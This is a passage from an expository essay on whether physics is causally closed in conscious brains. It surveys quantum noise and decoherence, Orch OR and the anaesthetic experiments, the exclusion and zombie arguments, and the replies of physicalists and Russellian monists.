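The theory would then have to define S and explain where the energy goes when a mass changes. Another way is to change the Born rule. In place of the usual p(a) = |ψₐ|² for an outcome a with coefficient ψₐ, the new rule would be

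p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ),

where M stands for something mental. Such a rule could speed up or slow down reactions in a brain without showing up in laboratory equipment, which isn't conscious. A serious proposal would have to state f and say what M is and how it changes.

This is a fair demand to make of a theory, but physicists don't need a rival rule to check whether the Born rule holds in a brain.

Carroll also concedes that collider data do not rule out laws that take effect only in very complex systems, because colliders study a few particles at a time. But such laws would break the rule that each field responds only to what is happening at its own location. An electron in a brain would have to respond to the complexity of everything around it. Particles in the brain are also sparse by the standards of particle physics. If the brain were divided into cubes with sides of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres,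 a natural length for an electron, there would be fewer than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

### Does a chess player override physics?

Laws of the kind in Carroll's concession would be an example of strong emergence, in which a whole has new powers that no one could derive, even in principle, from its parts and their laws. The physicist George Ellis is one of its best-known defenders. In *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020), he objects that philosophers usually discuss closure without any context, and he looks at engineering and biology instead. He argues that strong emergence happens there because causes run both upwards from the parts and downwards from the whole.

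Ellis uses chess as an example in *Reality goes beyond physics*. The rules of chess control how people move pieces all over the world, but they are not made of anything. They exist in books, videos, computer programs and millions of brains, so they are not identical to any one brain state. Ellis concludes that an abstract thing has physical effects, and that the mind, not physics, determines the move.

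The rules explain the move better than a list of electrons would, but they affect a player only through ink, sound or connections between nerve cells. Closure fails only if two players in exactly the same physical state and surroundings could have different chances of making a given move. Ellis doesn't describe any electron that departs from the Core Theory, and he writes that physics enables the move to take place, so the example as described is compatible with closure.

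Ellis also objects that Laplace's intelligence could not predict a player's thoughts from the state of the player's brain, because new information keeps arriving from outside. This is true of a brain taken alone, but the outside information also arrives physically, as when light carries the opponent's move to the player's eyes.

Biologists give similar examples, such as the many bacteria that switch genes on or off according to how many other bacteria are nearby. Carroll accepts that context matters in such cases, because a bacterium, unlike an electron, has internal parts that can detect and record its surroundings. Strong emergence would contradict the Core Theory only if electrons moved differently in a brain than they would elsewhere under the same local conditions.

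### The case for looking

Reading Carroll convinced the physicist Don Page that "we have virtually no direct evidence" about whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings, a point Carroll had not made (*Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, Page, 2020). Physicists do very few fundamental experiments inside conscious beings because inanimate matter is much easier to work with.

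Page proposes looking for signals in the brain that travel faster than light. A visual experience contains a lot of information, but only a handful of basic fields are active at any one point in the brain, so he infers that the experience must depend on many places at once. If the quantity that links the brain to experience also entered the equation for how the brain changes, signals might cross the relevant region faster than light. They would arrive ahead of light by at most about 10⁻¹⁷ seconds for a region of three nanometres, the smallest he considers plausible, and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds for a region of ten centimetres.

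One could send X-rays into one side of such a region and check whether any come out the other side too soon. The dose would have to be safe, the time differences are tiny, and the energy could be anywhere from 10⁻²⁰ to 10³ electron volts, or zero. Page thinks zero is the most plausible value, and doubts that anyone will settle the question in his lifetime.

The physicist Adrian Kent thinks new laws are more likely. *Quanta and Qualia* (Kent 2016) relies on an argument William James published in 1879. Pleasures tend to accompany things that help animals survive, such as food and companionship, and pains tend to accompany injury and thirst. If experience had no effects, natural selection could not explain this match, because animals would have behaved the same way even if injuries felt delightful. James concluded that experience affects behaviour. Kent also thinks the known laws can't explain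 experience, and concludes that there may be further laws by which it affects matter. A physicalist can accept James's argument but reject Kent's conclusion, because if pain is a brain process, it affects behaviour under the known laws.

To show that such a law is at least possible, Kent sketches a toy version. Let D be a complete pattern of experiences throughout history, and let P(D) be the probability that ordinary quantum theory gives it. The true probability would be

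C · P(D) · A(D),

where A depends only on the experiences and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are just two possible patterns, each with an ordinary probability of 50%, and A is 1.02 for the richer one and 1 for the other. The richer pattern then has a probability of 0.51/1.01, or about 50.5%. Over many generations, a slight preference of this kind might favour animals with richer experience.

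Kent does not believe this rule. It applies to whole histories, so some effects could seem to run backwards in time to people inside the world. It also doesn't solve James's puzzle, since a rule that favours more experience would work just as well if pain and pleasure were swapped. In 2016 he put the chance that consciousness causes departures from quantum theory at perhaps 15%, and the chance that experiments will detect them within 50 years at 3%. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), he gives new laws connected with consciousness a 20% chance. He acknowledges that nobody has seen dramatic anomalies in living creatures, so any effect must be subtle. These figures are one physicist's judgement, and they depend heavily on rejecting the physicalist's reply to James.

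His proposed tests don't require anyone to share that judgement. Experimenters could put viruses, then bacteria and perhaps larger creatures into superpositions of two places and check whether the interference agrees with quantum theory. They could look for unexpected outputs from quantum computers. They could also run a Bell test in which people choose the settings and watch the results themselves, far enough apart that no signal could pass between them while they did so. If choosing and seeing takes half a second, they would have to be at least 150,000 kilometres apart, so one might be on Earth and the other near the Moon. In the BIG Bell Test, people supplied the choices but instruments recorded the results.

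### Measuring physics in a conscious brain

Living brains provide somewhat more evidence than Page's remark suggests. A common type of MRI scanner makes hydrogen nuclei in the brain respond to radio waves at about 128 million cycles per second. A related technique identifies molecules by shifts in this frequency of a few parts per million, and the shifts match those of the same molecules in a test tube. If the magnetism of hydrogen nuclei changed by even a few parts per million in people who are awake, radiologists would have noticed. But each cubic centimetre of brain contains more than 10²² of these nuclei, and the scanner averages over them, so it would miss a rare, slight influence on a single ion channel.

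The most direct test of closure would be to record everything that reaches one nerve cell in an awake person, calculate the cell's chance of firing, and see whether its actual firing rate also depends on what the person decides or feels. This is far beyond current methods, because a cell can receive signals at thousands of junctions and nobody can calculate its behaviour from the Core Theory accurately enough.

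An easier test would start with a quantum event whose probability physicists already know. Suppose a single photon has an equal chance of taking either of two paths, and a detector on one path triggers a flash that a person can see. If a rule like Kent's made the flash 50.5% likely, experimenters would need about 250,000 trials to detect the difference at five standard deviations, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics. That would take about 70 hours at one trial per second. They would then repeat the series with a camera in place of the person, to rule out a fault in the equipment.

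A result that fits the ordinary Born rule would only limit the size of the effect for this one kind of experience, and the experiment might not detect a rule about whole histories at all. A clear deviation would contradict the Born rule, but some feature of brains other than experience might be responsible. To separate these possibilities, experimenters could use flashes that stimulate the eye and brain in nearly the same way each time but that people notice only on some trials.

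## Do quantum effects and random noise matter in the brain?

Nerve cells are noisy. If someone looks at the same picture twice, few cells in the visual cortex will fire at exactly the same moments both times. If quantum chance causes some of this noise, then indeterminism in physics affects thought. Some scientists also suggest that brains use quantum effects such as superposition to do things that ordinary electrical signals cannot, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for noise.

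### From ion channels to decisions

Much of a nerve cell's noise comes from its ion channels. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through single channels, which opened and closed at irregular times. A channel that opens for a millisecond lets several thousand ions through.

With many channels, the total current is much steadier. If a patch of membrane has 10,000 channels and each is open half the time, the number open typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, or 1%. With 100 channels, the typical difference is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Channel noise therefore matters most in very thin nerve fibres, where a single channel opening can occasionally set off a spike, the brief electrical pulse nerve cells use to signal.

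Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, are less reliable. A spike that reaches a synapse in the cortex often fails to release any of the chemical that carries the signal across. The chance of release varies widely and is below one half at many synapses. But a cell with thousands of synapses averages over many of these failures.

In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly sent the same current into nerve cells in slices of rat cortex. The timing of the spikes varied a lot between runs when the current was steady, but repeated to within a millisecond when the current fluctuated as natural input does. Much of the irregular firing in a living brain therefore seems to come from the cells' input, and less from how they produce spikes.

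Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, argue that unreliable synapses and varying input don't fully explain this irregular firing. They add that the standard account can't explain the rest, because Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for nerve signals are deterministic. But those equations describe the average behaviour of many ion channels, so they don't show that single channels are deterministic. A network of deterministic cells can also fire irregularly if it is chaotic.

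In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra spike in a cell of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the cells it connects to. If the effect keeps spreading, one channel opening by chance could change which cells fire a second later.

This need not change what the animal does. Noise can settle a close decision, but it rarely changes the outcome when the animal strongly prefers one option. Suppose a choice between tea and coffee depends on which of two groups of cells fires more spikes. If the difference between the groups averages zero and typically varies by 100 spikes, one extra spike changes the choice about once in 250 times. If that spike causes 28 more in the same group, it changes the choice about once in nine times. But if the person strongly prefers tea, and the tea group leads by 500 spikes on average, one extra spike changes the choice less than once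 in 10 million times.

### Thermal noise and quantum chance

Most of this noise comes from heat. Channels are proteins that jitter and change shape as water molecules strike them. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, points out that such jitter also occurs in classical physics. If molecules followed Newton's laws, their exact positions and velocities would normally determine when each channel opened, even though the openings would look random. Noisy channels are therefore not evidence against determinism.

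But real molecules follow quantum laws. By Tegmark's figures, a collision at body temperature fixes an ion's position only to within about 0.03 nanometres, about a tenth of the width of a water molecule. When two molecules collide, an offset of that size changes their rebound angle by ten degrees or more, and later collisions magnify the difference. By this rough calculation, within about a trillionth of a second, quantum uncertainty affects which molecules collide.

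If quantum chance is real, it probably affects when ion channels open. If Bohm's theory or many worlds is correct, the complete quantum state has only one future, but the noise in the brain looks the same, so recordings from nerve cells can't show which view is true.

Quantum events can affect behavior more directly through the eye. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński mention in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that cells in the retina can respond to individual photons. If someone sits in the dark and presses a button when they see a very faint flash, a few quantum events determine whether they press it.

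### How fast superpositions decohere

A quantum computer needs the alternatives in a superposition to interfere, so chance alone is not enough. When alternatives interfere, their coefficients add up or cancel out before the Born rule turns them into probabilities. Decoherence is the loss of this interference through interaction with the surroundings. If an ion is in a superposition of two places, a water molecule that bounces off it leaves in a different direction for each place. The molecule's path then records where the ion was, and the alternatives can no longer interfere unless something undoes the record exactly.

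Tegmark calculated how quickly this would happen if a nerve cell were in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a typical long nerve fibre fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so the superposition would put a million ions both inside and outside the cell. If each of N ions has Λ collisions per second, interference lasts for about

τ = 1/(NΛ).

A single ion collides with something about every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so a superposition involving a million ions would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Nerve cells and thoughts change over roughly 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds, so the superposition would end long before it could help with any calculation. Even if only one ion crossed the membrane, the superposition would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

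This is a strong argument against quantum computing with spikes, but it does not remove chance from the brain, because decoherence leaves each possible outcome with its usual probability. The physicist Henry Stapp has argued that a few calcium ions at synapses could determine which of many patterns of activity a whole brain settles into. Decoherence would stop those patterns from interfering, but which one occurs could still depend on quantum chance.

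### The Penrose-Hameroff proposal

Penrose developed his idea of an uncomputable process in microtubules with the American anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. Their theory is called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Microtubules are hollow tubes of the protein tubulin, about 24 nanometres wide, that help cells keep their shape and serve as tracks for transport.

In Orch OR, each tubulin can take two slightly different shapes or be in a superposition of both. Many tubulins share one superposition, and the cell's activity influences how it develops. The alternatives have slightly different arrangements of mass, so by Penrose's untested formula, τ ≈ ħ/E, the superposition collapses sooner the more their gravitational fields differ. Penrose holds that the outcome is neither random nor computable. Each collapse is a moment of experience, and the tubulin shapes it selects affect when nerve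 cells fire.

More tubulins mean a larger E and a faster collapse. Ma and Wang (2026) report in *Quantum theories of consciousness* that the original version set the collapse time τ at 25 milliseconds to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second. This requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. A later version allows collapse after 10⁻⁷ seconds, which leaves less time for decoherence but requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins. By Ma and Wang's totals for the brain, that is all the tubulin in about ten million nerve cells.

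Orch OR requires the superposition to avoid decoherence until it collapses. Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule lasts only 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hagan and colleagues dispute this figure, though they accept his estimate for firing nerve cells, which Orch OR doesn't need to be in superposition. Tegmark assumed that a wave of electric charge was in two places at least 24 nanometres apart, but in Orch OR the atomic nuclei in tubulin are displaced only by about their own width, roughly 10⁻¹⁵ metres. A smaller displacement slows decoherence. Hagan and colleagues also assumed a weaker electrical effect from the surroundings, and estimated that the superposition lasts 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

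| Calculation | Superposition | Decoherence time |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Nerve cell firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ s |
| Tegmark | Wave of charge in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ s |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin in two shapes | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s |
| Hagan and colleagues | The same, shielded by gel and ordered water | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ s |

Only the last of these would be long enough for a collapse after 25 milliseconds. Hagan and colleagues suggest that a protein gel forms around bundles of microtubules, and that layers of ordered water help isolate them. In 2004, *Quantum Models of Mind* recalculated the times for microtubules and got 10⁻⁹ seconds for the effect of nearby ions and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for electric dipoles.

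Hagan and colleagues are right that Tegmark calculated something other than Orch OR, but their estimate has two weaknesses. First, it uses the electric dipole of a single tubulin, and a superposition of billions gives the surroundings many more chances to record the difference. Even if the decoherence time fell only with the square root of the number of tubulins, 2 × 10¹⁰ of them would reduce it from 10⁻⁴ seconds to less than a billionth of a second. Second, the displacement is only the width of one atomic nucleus. Heat shakes the atoms in a protein more than 10,000 times as far, and it is unclear how such a small displacement could control what the protein does next.

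They also object that Tegmark's formula predicts that decoherence gets faster as temperature falls, whereas experiments show that it gets slower. This is a good reason not to use the formula near absolute zero, but Tegmark used it at body temperature.

Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, adds that Tegmark assumed thermal equilibrium, whereas living cells, like lasers, receive a constant supply of energy. Such a supply can sometimes keep a quantum system orderly at high temperatures. But Wiest also cites a study of such systems that concluded the brain is too cold for this effect, though the study modelled chains of molecules, not tubes.

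### Anaesthetics and microtubules

Orch OR predicts that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disturbing quantum states in microtubules. Wiest's case that anaesthetic gases have one main target begins with two old findings. The gases are more potent the better they dissolve in olive oil, and doses of different gases add together, so half a dose of isoflurane with half a dose of cyclopropane works like a full dose of either. This holds even though isoflurane acts much more strongly on one important class of receptor, the GABA receptors. Wiest argues that no combination of ion channels explains this pattern, and that microtubules might explain it.

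The main behavioural test came from Wiest's own laboratory. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave eight male rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and measured how long the rats took under 4% isoflurane to lose the ability to turn over when placed on their backs. The rats took 69 seconds longer on average after the drug than before it (p = 0.0016), and seven of the eight took longer.

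However, every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so the rats might have got used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this could explain at most 40 seconds of the delay. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the whole delay was 12.8 to 43 seconds, which includes 40. Four other rats that never received the drug slowed too, by 69 seconds, though over about 70 days. A parallel group that received only dummy injections on the same schedule would have made the result much more convincing.

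Other studies suggest the same. Ma and Wang cite a 2025 experiment in mice that broadly replicated the result with different drugs. According to Khan and colleagues, breast cancer patients who had taken microtubule-stabilising drugs needed more opioid painkillers during surgery and had a larger rise in blood pressure at the first cut, but they did not need more anaesthetic.

Even if microtubules affect anaesthesia, quantum states may not be involved. Cells move mitochondria, which supply their energy, along microtubules. *In vivo changes in zebrafish anesthetic sensitivity* (Dubey, Datta and colleagues, 2026) reports that fish lacking one of the proteins that carry mitochondria were more sensitive to the anaesthetics propofol and etomidate. Both drugs also slowed mitochondria in nerve cells from normal fish.

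Anaesthetics also have well-supported targets elsewhere. Wiest accepts that GABA receptors contribute to the effect of isoflurane, because mice without working GABA receptors are somewhat resistant to it. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) reports that mice are also resistant if they have an altered calcium channel that isoflurane can't activate. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their result may fit ordinary theories of consciousness.

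### Quantum effects in microtubules

Kalra, Benny and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules*, looked for a quantum effect more directly, in microtubules outside cells. They used light to excite tryptophan, one of the building blocks of tubulin, and measured how far the energy spread. The distance was 6.6 nanometres, less than the length of one tubulin. Etomidate reduced it to 5.6 nanometres and isoflurane to 5.8. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) reports that Kalra's team attributed the reduction to a change in how the material screens electric forces.

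In 2024 another group reported superradiance in microtubules at room temperature. In superradiance, many molecules share the energy of absorbed light and release it together, faster than they would separately. The effect was stronger in larger structures. This is a real collective quantum effect, but it involves ultraviolet light and does not show that tubulin shapes stay in superposition for milliseconds. It also has not yet been connected to anaesthesia. In October 2026 *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* still listed the idea that anaesthetics weaken this signal as a prediction to test.

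A rival theory places the quantum effects in atomic nuclei, whose spins are better isolated from their surroundings. The physicist Matthew Fisher suggested in 2015 that clusters of calcium and phosphate could carry entangled phosphorus nuclei into different nerve cells and make them release signals together. Ma and Wang describe mixed results. Forms of xenon whose nuclei have spin are weaker anaesthetics in mice than forms without it, a difference that xenon's ordinary chemistry doesn't easily explain. But calcium with and without nuclear spin had the same effect on anaesthetised mice, and nobody has observed entanglement in the proposed clusters.

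Wiest also relies on brain scans by Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez, who found a signal that followed the heartbeat and took it as a sign of entanglement. Critics think blood flow and the pulsing of the brain might explain the signal. Ma and Wang found no independent replication.

A quantum effect in microtubules would fall far short of what Penrose's theory requires, because a Turing machine can calculate anything a quantum computer can. The collapse itself would have to be uncomputable in a way the brain could use. If all the outcomes together followed the Born rule, a computer with a source of random numbers could produce brain activity with the same statistics. Random numbers don't let a computer solve the halting problem, so such collapses would not give mathematicians the ability Penrose thinks they have. His theory therefore seems to need outcomes that depart from the Born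 rule, and none of these experiments looked for that.

Theories that attribute consciousness to quantum effects in microtubules must also explain how those effects are linked to experience. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* (2026) describes an objection by Bernard Baars and David Edelman that microtubules also occur in plants and in parts of the brain that seem to have no role in consciousness, so their presence can't be enough for experience. A defender can reply that only large, organised superpositions produce experience, but then needs evidence that these occur when people are conscious and not otherwise.

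### Can a mind choose quantum outcomes?

Some theories use quantum chance to give a non-physical mind a way to affect the brain. The neuroscientist John Eccles proposed that the mind alters the probability that a synapse releases neurotransmitter, without adding any energy. Suppose the physical state of a synapse gives a release probability of 30%, and an intention raises it to 33%. Experimenters could detect the difference at five standard deviations with about 6,000 spikes, if they could keep the physical conditions the same. If the intention left every probability unchanged, synapses would behave just as they would without it.

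If the mind selected individual releases while keeping their overall frequency at 30%, its influence would still be measurable. The frequency would depend on the intention in physically identical cases, as with the nerve cell that fires exactly when its owner decides to move, and so would depart from the Born rule.

Stapp (1999), in *Attention, Intention, and Will in Quantum Physics*, rejects quantum randomness as a basis for free will, because actions that depended on chance would undermine personal responsibility even more than determinism does. To avoid this problem, he proposes that the mind chooses which question to put to nature, and the Born rule gives the probability of each answer.

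This choice can matter because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement holds a system in place. For example, if a system would change completely from state A to state B in one second, a single measurement at the end always gives B. With ten measurements at equal intervals, the chance of finding the system in A every time is (cos² 9°)¹⁰, or 78%. With 100, it is 98%. Measuring more often changes what happens, though every result still follows the Born rule. Stapp suggests that a person can hold a useful pattern of brain activity in place this way by paying attention.

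Decoherence makes it hard to see how this could work in a brain. The Zeno effect slows a change only while the alternatives can still interfere. Tegmark estimates that the surroundings destroy interference between patterns of firing almost at once, after which further measurements by a mind would make no difference. The theory also has to explain what determines the questions. If the brain's physical state does, the mind adds nothing to physics. If a non-physical mind chooses them, physically identical brains could show a given behaviour at different frequencies depending on its choices, which experiments could in principle detect.

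*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) groups the cognitive scientist Tom Froese with Eccles and Penrose, though his irruption theory takes a different approach. Froese holds that motives affect behaviour in a way no physical description can make intelligible, so their influence appears in the body as extra unpredictability. He suggests looking for it in the entropy of brain activity, a measure of how varied that activity is.

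More varied brain activity would not be enough to support Froese's theory, because a demanding task may increase variation for ordinary reasons. Experimenters would have to show that the variation exceeded what the cells' physical state allowed. Extra events that were random with respect to a person's motives would also not help carry out those motives. If the events did match the motives, they would follow a pattern, and the theory would face the same test as Eccles's.

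## If physics is complete, what fixes consciousness?

Suppose someone burns a finger and pulls it away. If causal closure holds, physical events in the nerves and muscles caused the movement, or at least fixed its probability. The pain may be one of those physical events. If it is something extra, it is hard to see how it could contribute to the movement. There is less evidence for closure in conscious brains than in other matter, but we can ask what would follow if it held there too.

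### The exclusion argument

Many philosophers use closure to argue that experience must be physical. They call this the exclusion argument, because a physical cause seems to leave no room for any other. Kim's version is the best known, but Menzies (2015), in *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism*, sets out a simpler one by Papineau, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. Applied to experience, its steps are:

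1. Experiences have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of experiences do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
4. Therefore, experiences are physical events.

Suppose someone decides to throw a ball. The conscious decision makes the arm move, and by closure some brain event is also enough to make it move. If the decision and the brain event were separate, the movement would have two sufficient causes, like the death of a man hit by two bullets at once, each enough to kill him. That can happen, but it would be very odd if it happened every time anyone acted. The simplest conclusion is that the decision is the brain event.

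The argument does not need determinism. Menzies notes that it also works if physical causes fix only the chance of each physical effect. A separate, non-physical decision would violate closure if it changed that chance, and would add nothing if it did not.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or find a fault in the reasoning.

| View | What it denies | What happens when someone burns a finger |
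|---|---|---|
| Interactionism | Closure (2) | A non-physical pain changes what the nerve cells do |
| Epiphenomenalism | That experiences have physical effects (1) | The brain produces both the pain and the movement, and the pain does nothing |
| Non-reductive physicalism | The ban on double causes (3), or that the conclusion follows | The pain depends entirely on a brain event but is not identical to it |
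| Identity theory | Nothing | The pain is the brain event that moves the hand |

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley defended epiphenomenalism in 1874, comparing consciousness to a steam engine's whistle, which the engine sounds but which does nothing to drive it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors at the time used the word "epiphenomenon" for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it. The usual objection is that the view is absurd, since pain obviously makes people pull their hands away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epiphenomenalists reply that it is never obvious what causes what. When one cartoon character punches another, the punch seems to cause the fall, but neither drawing affects the other.

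Each experience seems to have a matching brain state, but this match is no evidence for or against experience having effects. Some people infer from it that experience has no effects. *On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) points out that the record of past events would show the same perfect match if experience did have effects.

Non-reductive physicalists hold that different brain events could underlie the same experience, so the experience can't be identical to any one of them. Most of them answer the argument by accepting that an effect can have two causes. They say a decision always comes with the brain event that fixes it, whereas two bullets hit the same target together only by coincidence. Menzies finds this unconvincing because one of the two causes still looks superfluous.

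Menzies's own reply is that a "sufficient cause" may not be a cause. If a man takes contraceptive pills, the laws of biology guarantee that he won't get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. A real cause has to make a difference, meaning that the effect occurs if the cause does and would not have occurred without it. Flipping a light switch quickly is enough to turn on the light, but the quickness makes no difference, since a slow flip would work too.

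Menzies treats the decision to throw a ball in the same way. The exact pattern of nerve activity was enough to move the arm. But if that pattern had not occurred, a slightly different one would have carried the same decision, and the arm would still have moved. Only the decision made a difference to whether the arm moved, so the decision can be distinct from the pattern without the movement having two causes.

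An identity theorist can answer that Menzies has picked too precise a brain event. The broader state of having any one of the many brain patterns that would suffice also makes the difference, and that state is arguably physical. Menzies also assumes that the brain fixes the decision, so his reply doesn't help anyone who doubts that the brain alone fixes experience.

### The zombie argument

Chalmers's best-known argument concerns exactly this doubt. In philosophy, a zombie is a creature that matches a human being in every physical respect but has no experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* notes that few people, if any, think zombies exist. The question is whether they could have existed, perhaps in a world with different laws about experience. Carroll gives the argument in four steps:

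1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. Therefore, consciousness is not physical.

Kent describes a world that starts in the same physical state as ours and follows the same physical laws. Every random quantum event also turns out the same way, so every atom moves as it does here. People laugh, cry and cheer for their teams, but nobody feels anything.

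The zombie argument accepts that physics is causally closed. Physical causes account for every movement in the zombie world, so they must be able to account for every movement in ours, and Menzies points out that Chalmers does not question this. Determinism doesn't fix consciousness either, because the two runs of world A match in every cell while the row sees different colours in each.

Chalmers therefore proposes further basic laws that link physical states to experiences. If such laws hold in the actual world, two people in exactly the same physical state will have the same experience. But physics alone would not guarantee this, because the linking laws do not follow from it.

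According to Kent, a linking law would have to assign to each physical state S an experience C(S), which could be empty. It would also have to leave out most of what goes on in the brain. By Kent's estimate, a brain's 10¹¹ nerve cells produce about 10¹³ signals a second, but deciding whether a string of letters is a word may take only about 100 bits a second. Kent argues that no known law of physics determines which information reaches consciousness. A physicalist could answer that neuroscientists, rather than physicists, should look for what determines this by studying how some signals spread through the brain and guide what a person does and says.

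### How physicalists answer

Some physicalists respond that zombies are not really conceivable. People can think they are imagining something when they have only failed to notice a contradiction. For instance, someone might believe they can imagine a largest prime number until they see the proof that there isn't one. Similarly, a creature that perceives, remembers, reasons and describes its own inner states may have to be conscious, even if this is hard to see.

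A more popular response is that zombies are conceivable but impossible. Before anyone knew chemistry, people could conceive of water that contained no hydrogen. But water is H₂O, so such water is impossible. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that pain is different. People who think they are imagining water without hydrogen are imagining some other liquid that looks and tastes like water. Nothing could feel exactly like pain without being pain, so the conceivability of zombies can't be explained in the same way. Many physicalists reply that people have two ways of thinking about the same brain state, one from having it and one from studying it. On this view, reasoning alone can't get from one to the other, so a zombie seems possible even though it isn't.

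Carroll, following several philosophers, points out that the rule that whatever is conceivable is possible can also be used to argue that zombies are impossible. It is conceivable that consciousness is only a way of describing what certain physical systems do, so by this rule it is possible. But if purely physical processes could ever amount to consciousness, a physical copy of a conscious person would have to be conscious, so zombies would be impossible. The two arguments reach opposite conclusions, so either the rule is wrong or one of the two situations is not really conceivable. Carroll doubts that either argument will persuade anyone who already accepts the other.

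A survey from 2020 shows how philosophers divide. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 1,785 philosophers completed it, 23% of those invited. The invitations went mostly to philosophers in English-speaking countries. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these shares of people who accept or lean towards each answer:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Physicalism 52%, non-physicalism 32% |
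| Are zombies possible? | Inconceivable 16%, conceivable but not possible 37%, possible 24% |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62%, no 30% |
| Which theory of consciousness is right? | Functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 8%, eliminativism 5% |

The "hard problem" is Chalmers's name for the question of why physical processes come with experience at all. Functionalists define mental states by what they do, panpsychists think even very simple things have some experience, and eliminativists think consciousness as people usually understand it does not exist.

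A small majority of the philosophers surveyed accept physicalism, and about the same share think zombies are impossible. A larger majority think there is a hard problem. If similar groups answered the questions on physicalism and the hard problem, at least 14% must accept both. Judging by the figures, most philosophers who think zombies are impossible don't claim that the idea makes no sense.

Laypeople seem divided too. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) found that survey participants generally thought digestion was physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness.

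### Would a zombie say the same words?

A zombie moves exactly as its conscious double does, so it makes the same sounds. Carroll remarks that the zombie world contains a zombie Carroll who wrote the same article about consciousness. Henson (2012), in *Consciousness in Physics*, asks why the physicist Don Page's double in such a world would present theories of consciousness. The explanation has to be physical, since the zombie world contains nothing else. The same physical events happen in our world, so they would explain our words too.

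Carroll uses this to argue that mental properties which change no behaviour explain nothing. Suppose a physical state P always produces a mental state M, which always leads to behaviour B. If P fixes M, then as far as behaviour is concerned the chain

P → M → B

does the same job as P → B. "Behaviour" covers a great deal here, including crying at a funeral, proposing marriage and arguing about consciousness. If M affects none of this, a person is like a zombie carrying a sealed box of experiences. The zombie can't look inside, because what it learned would change what it said.

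Carroll adds that the zombie argument undermines itself. People think they are not zombies because they look inward and find experiences. A zombie's brain would go through the same steps and reach the same conclusion, so looking inward can't be a reliable test. Yet looking inward provides the main reason to think that physics leaves something out. Chalmers answers that conscious people are directly aware of their experience, which gives them evidence that zombies lack. Even if this is true, that evidence doesn't influence what anyone says or writes, including Chalmers's own writing about zombies.

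Carroll was responding to the philosopher Philip Goff's book *Galileo's Error*. In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff replies by appealing to Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only structure and behaviour, and that consciousness belongs to the inner nature of what has that structure. Bertrand Russell developed a version of this view in the 1920s. For example, physicists describe electric charge by what charged things do, such as attracting and repelling each other, not by what charge is in itself. Goff compares doing physics to playing chess without knowing what the pieces are made of.

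In Goff's panpsychist version, charge, mass and spin are very simple forms of consciousness. P and M are then the same thing, so P does not cause M, and M has physical effects, because when charge moves an electron, consciousness is moving it. Carroll objects that an electron's charge never changes, whereas experience changes all the time. Goff answers that human experience changes because the brain does, and that a very simple mind could have the same experience for ever.

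This does give experience a causal role. Russellian monists can accept every step of the exclusion argument, as long as "physical" includes the inner nature of physical things. But Carroll's point about words still has some force. In a universe with the same structure as ours, but where the inner nature of charge involves no experience, people would describe their feelings just as we do. So in our universe, conscious things would cause our words, but their being conscious would make no difference to which words we used. Russellian monists also have no agreed explanation of how the tiny experiences of particles combine into one human mind.

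Goff is open to another version, which adds strong emergence in the brain. An intelligence like Laplace's that knew only the Core Theory would then make false predictions about where some particles in the brain will be. Goff thinks this would leave the Core Theory intact, because the theory would still be right about what the particles contribute, and the brain would contribute something more. Carroll holds that the Core Theory predicts what any brain will do, so one must either accept the prediction or change the theory. If an electron ends up somewhere other than the theory predicts, it seems artificial to say that the theory was right about that electron. Goff considers it an open question whether such effects exist, because brain scans are coarse, and each pixel of a typical scan covers about 5.5 million nerve cells.

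### Why pain hurts

Kent's case for new laws relies on William James's argument that pleasure and pain fit survival too well to have no effects. James's example was an animal that enjoyed suffocating. If the pleasure made it put its head under water, it would live for only four or five minutes. Natural selection would therefore remove such animals, but it couldn't do so on the basis of their pleasure if that pleasure had no effects.

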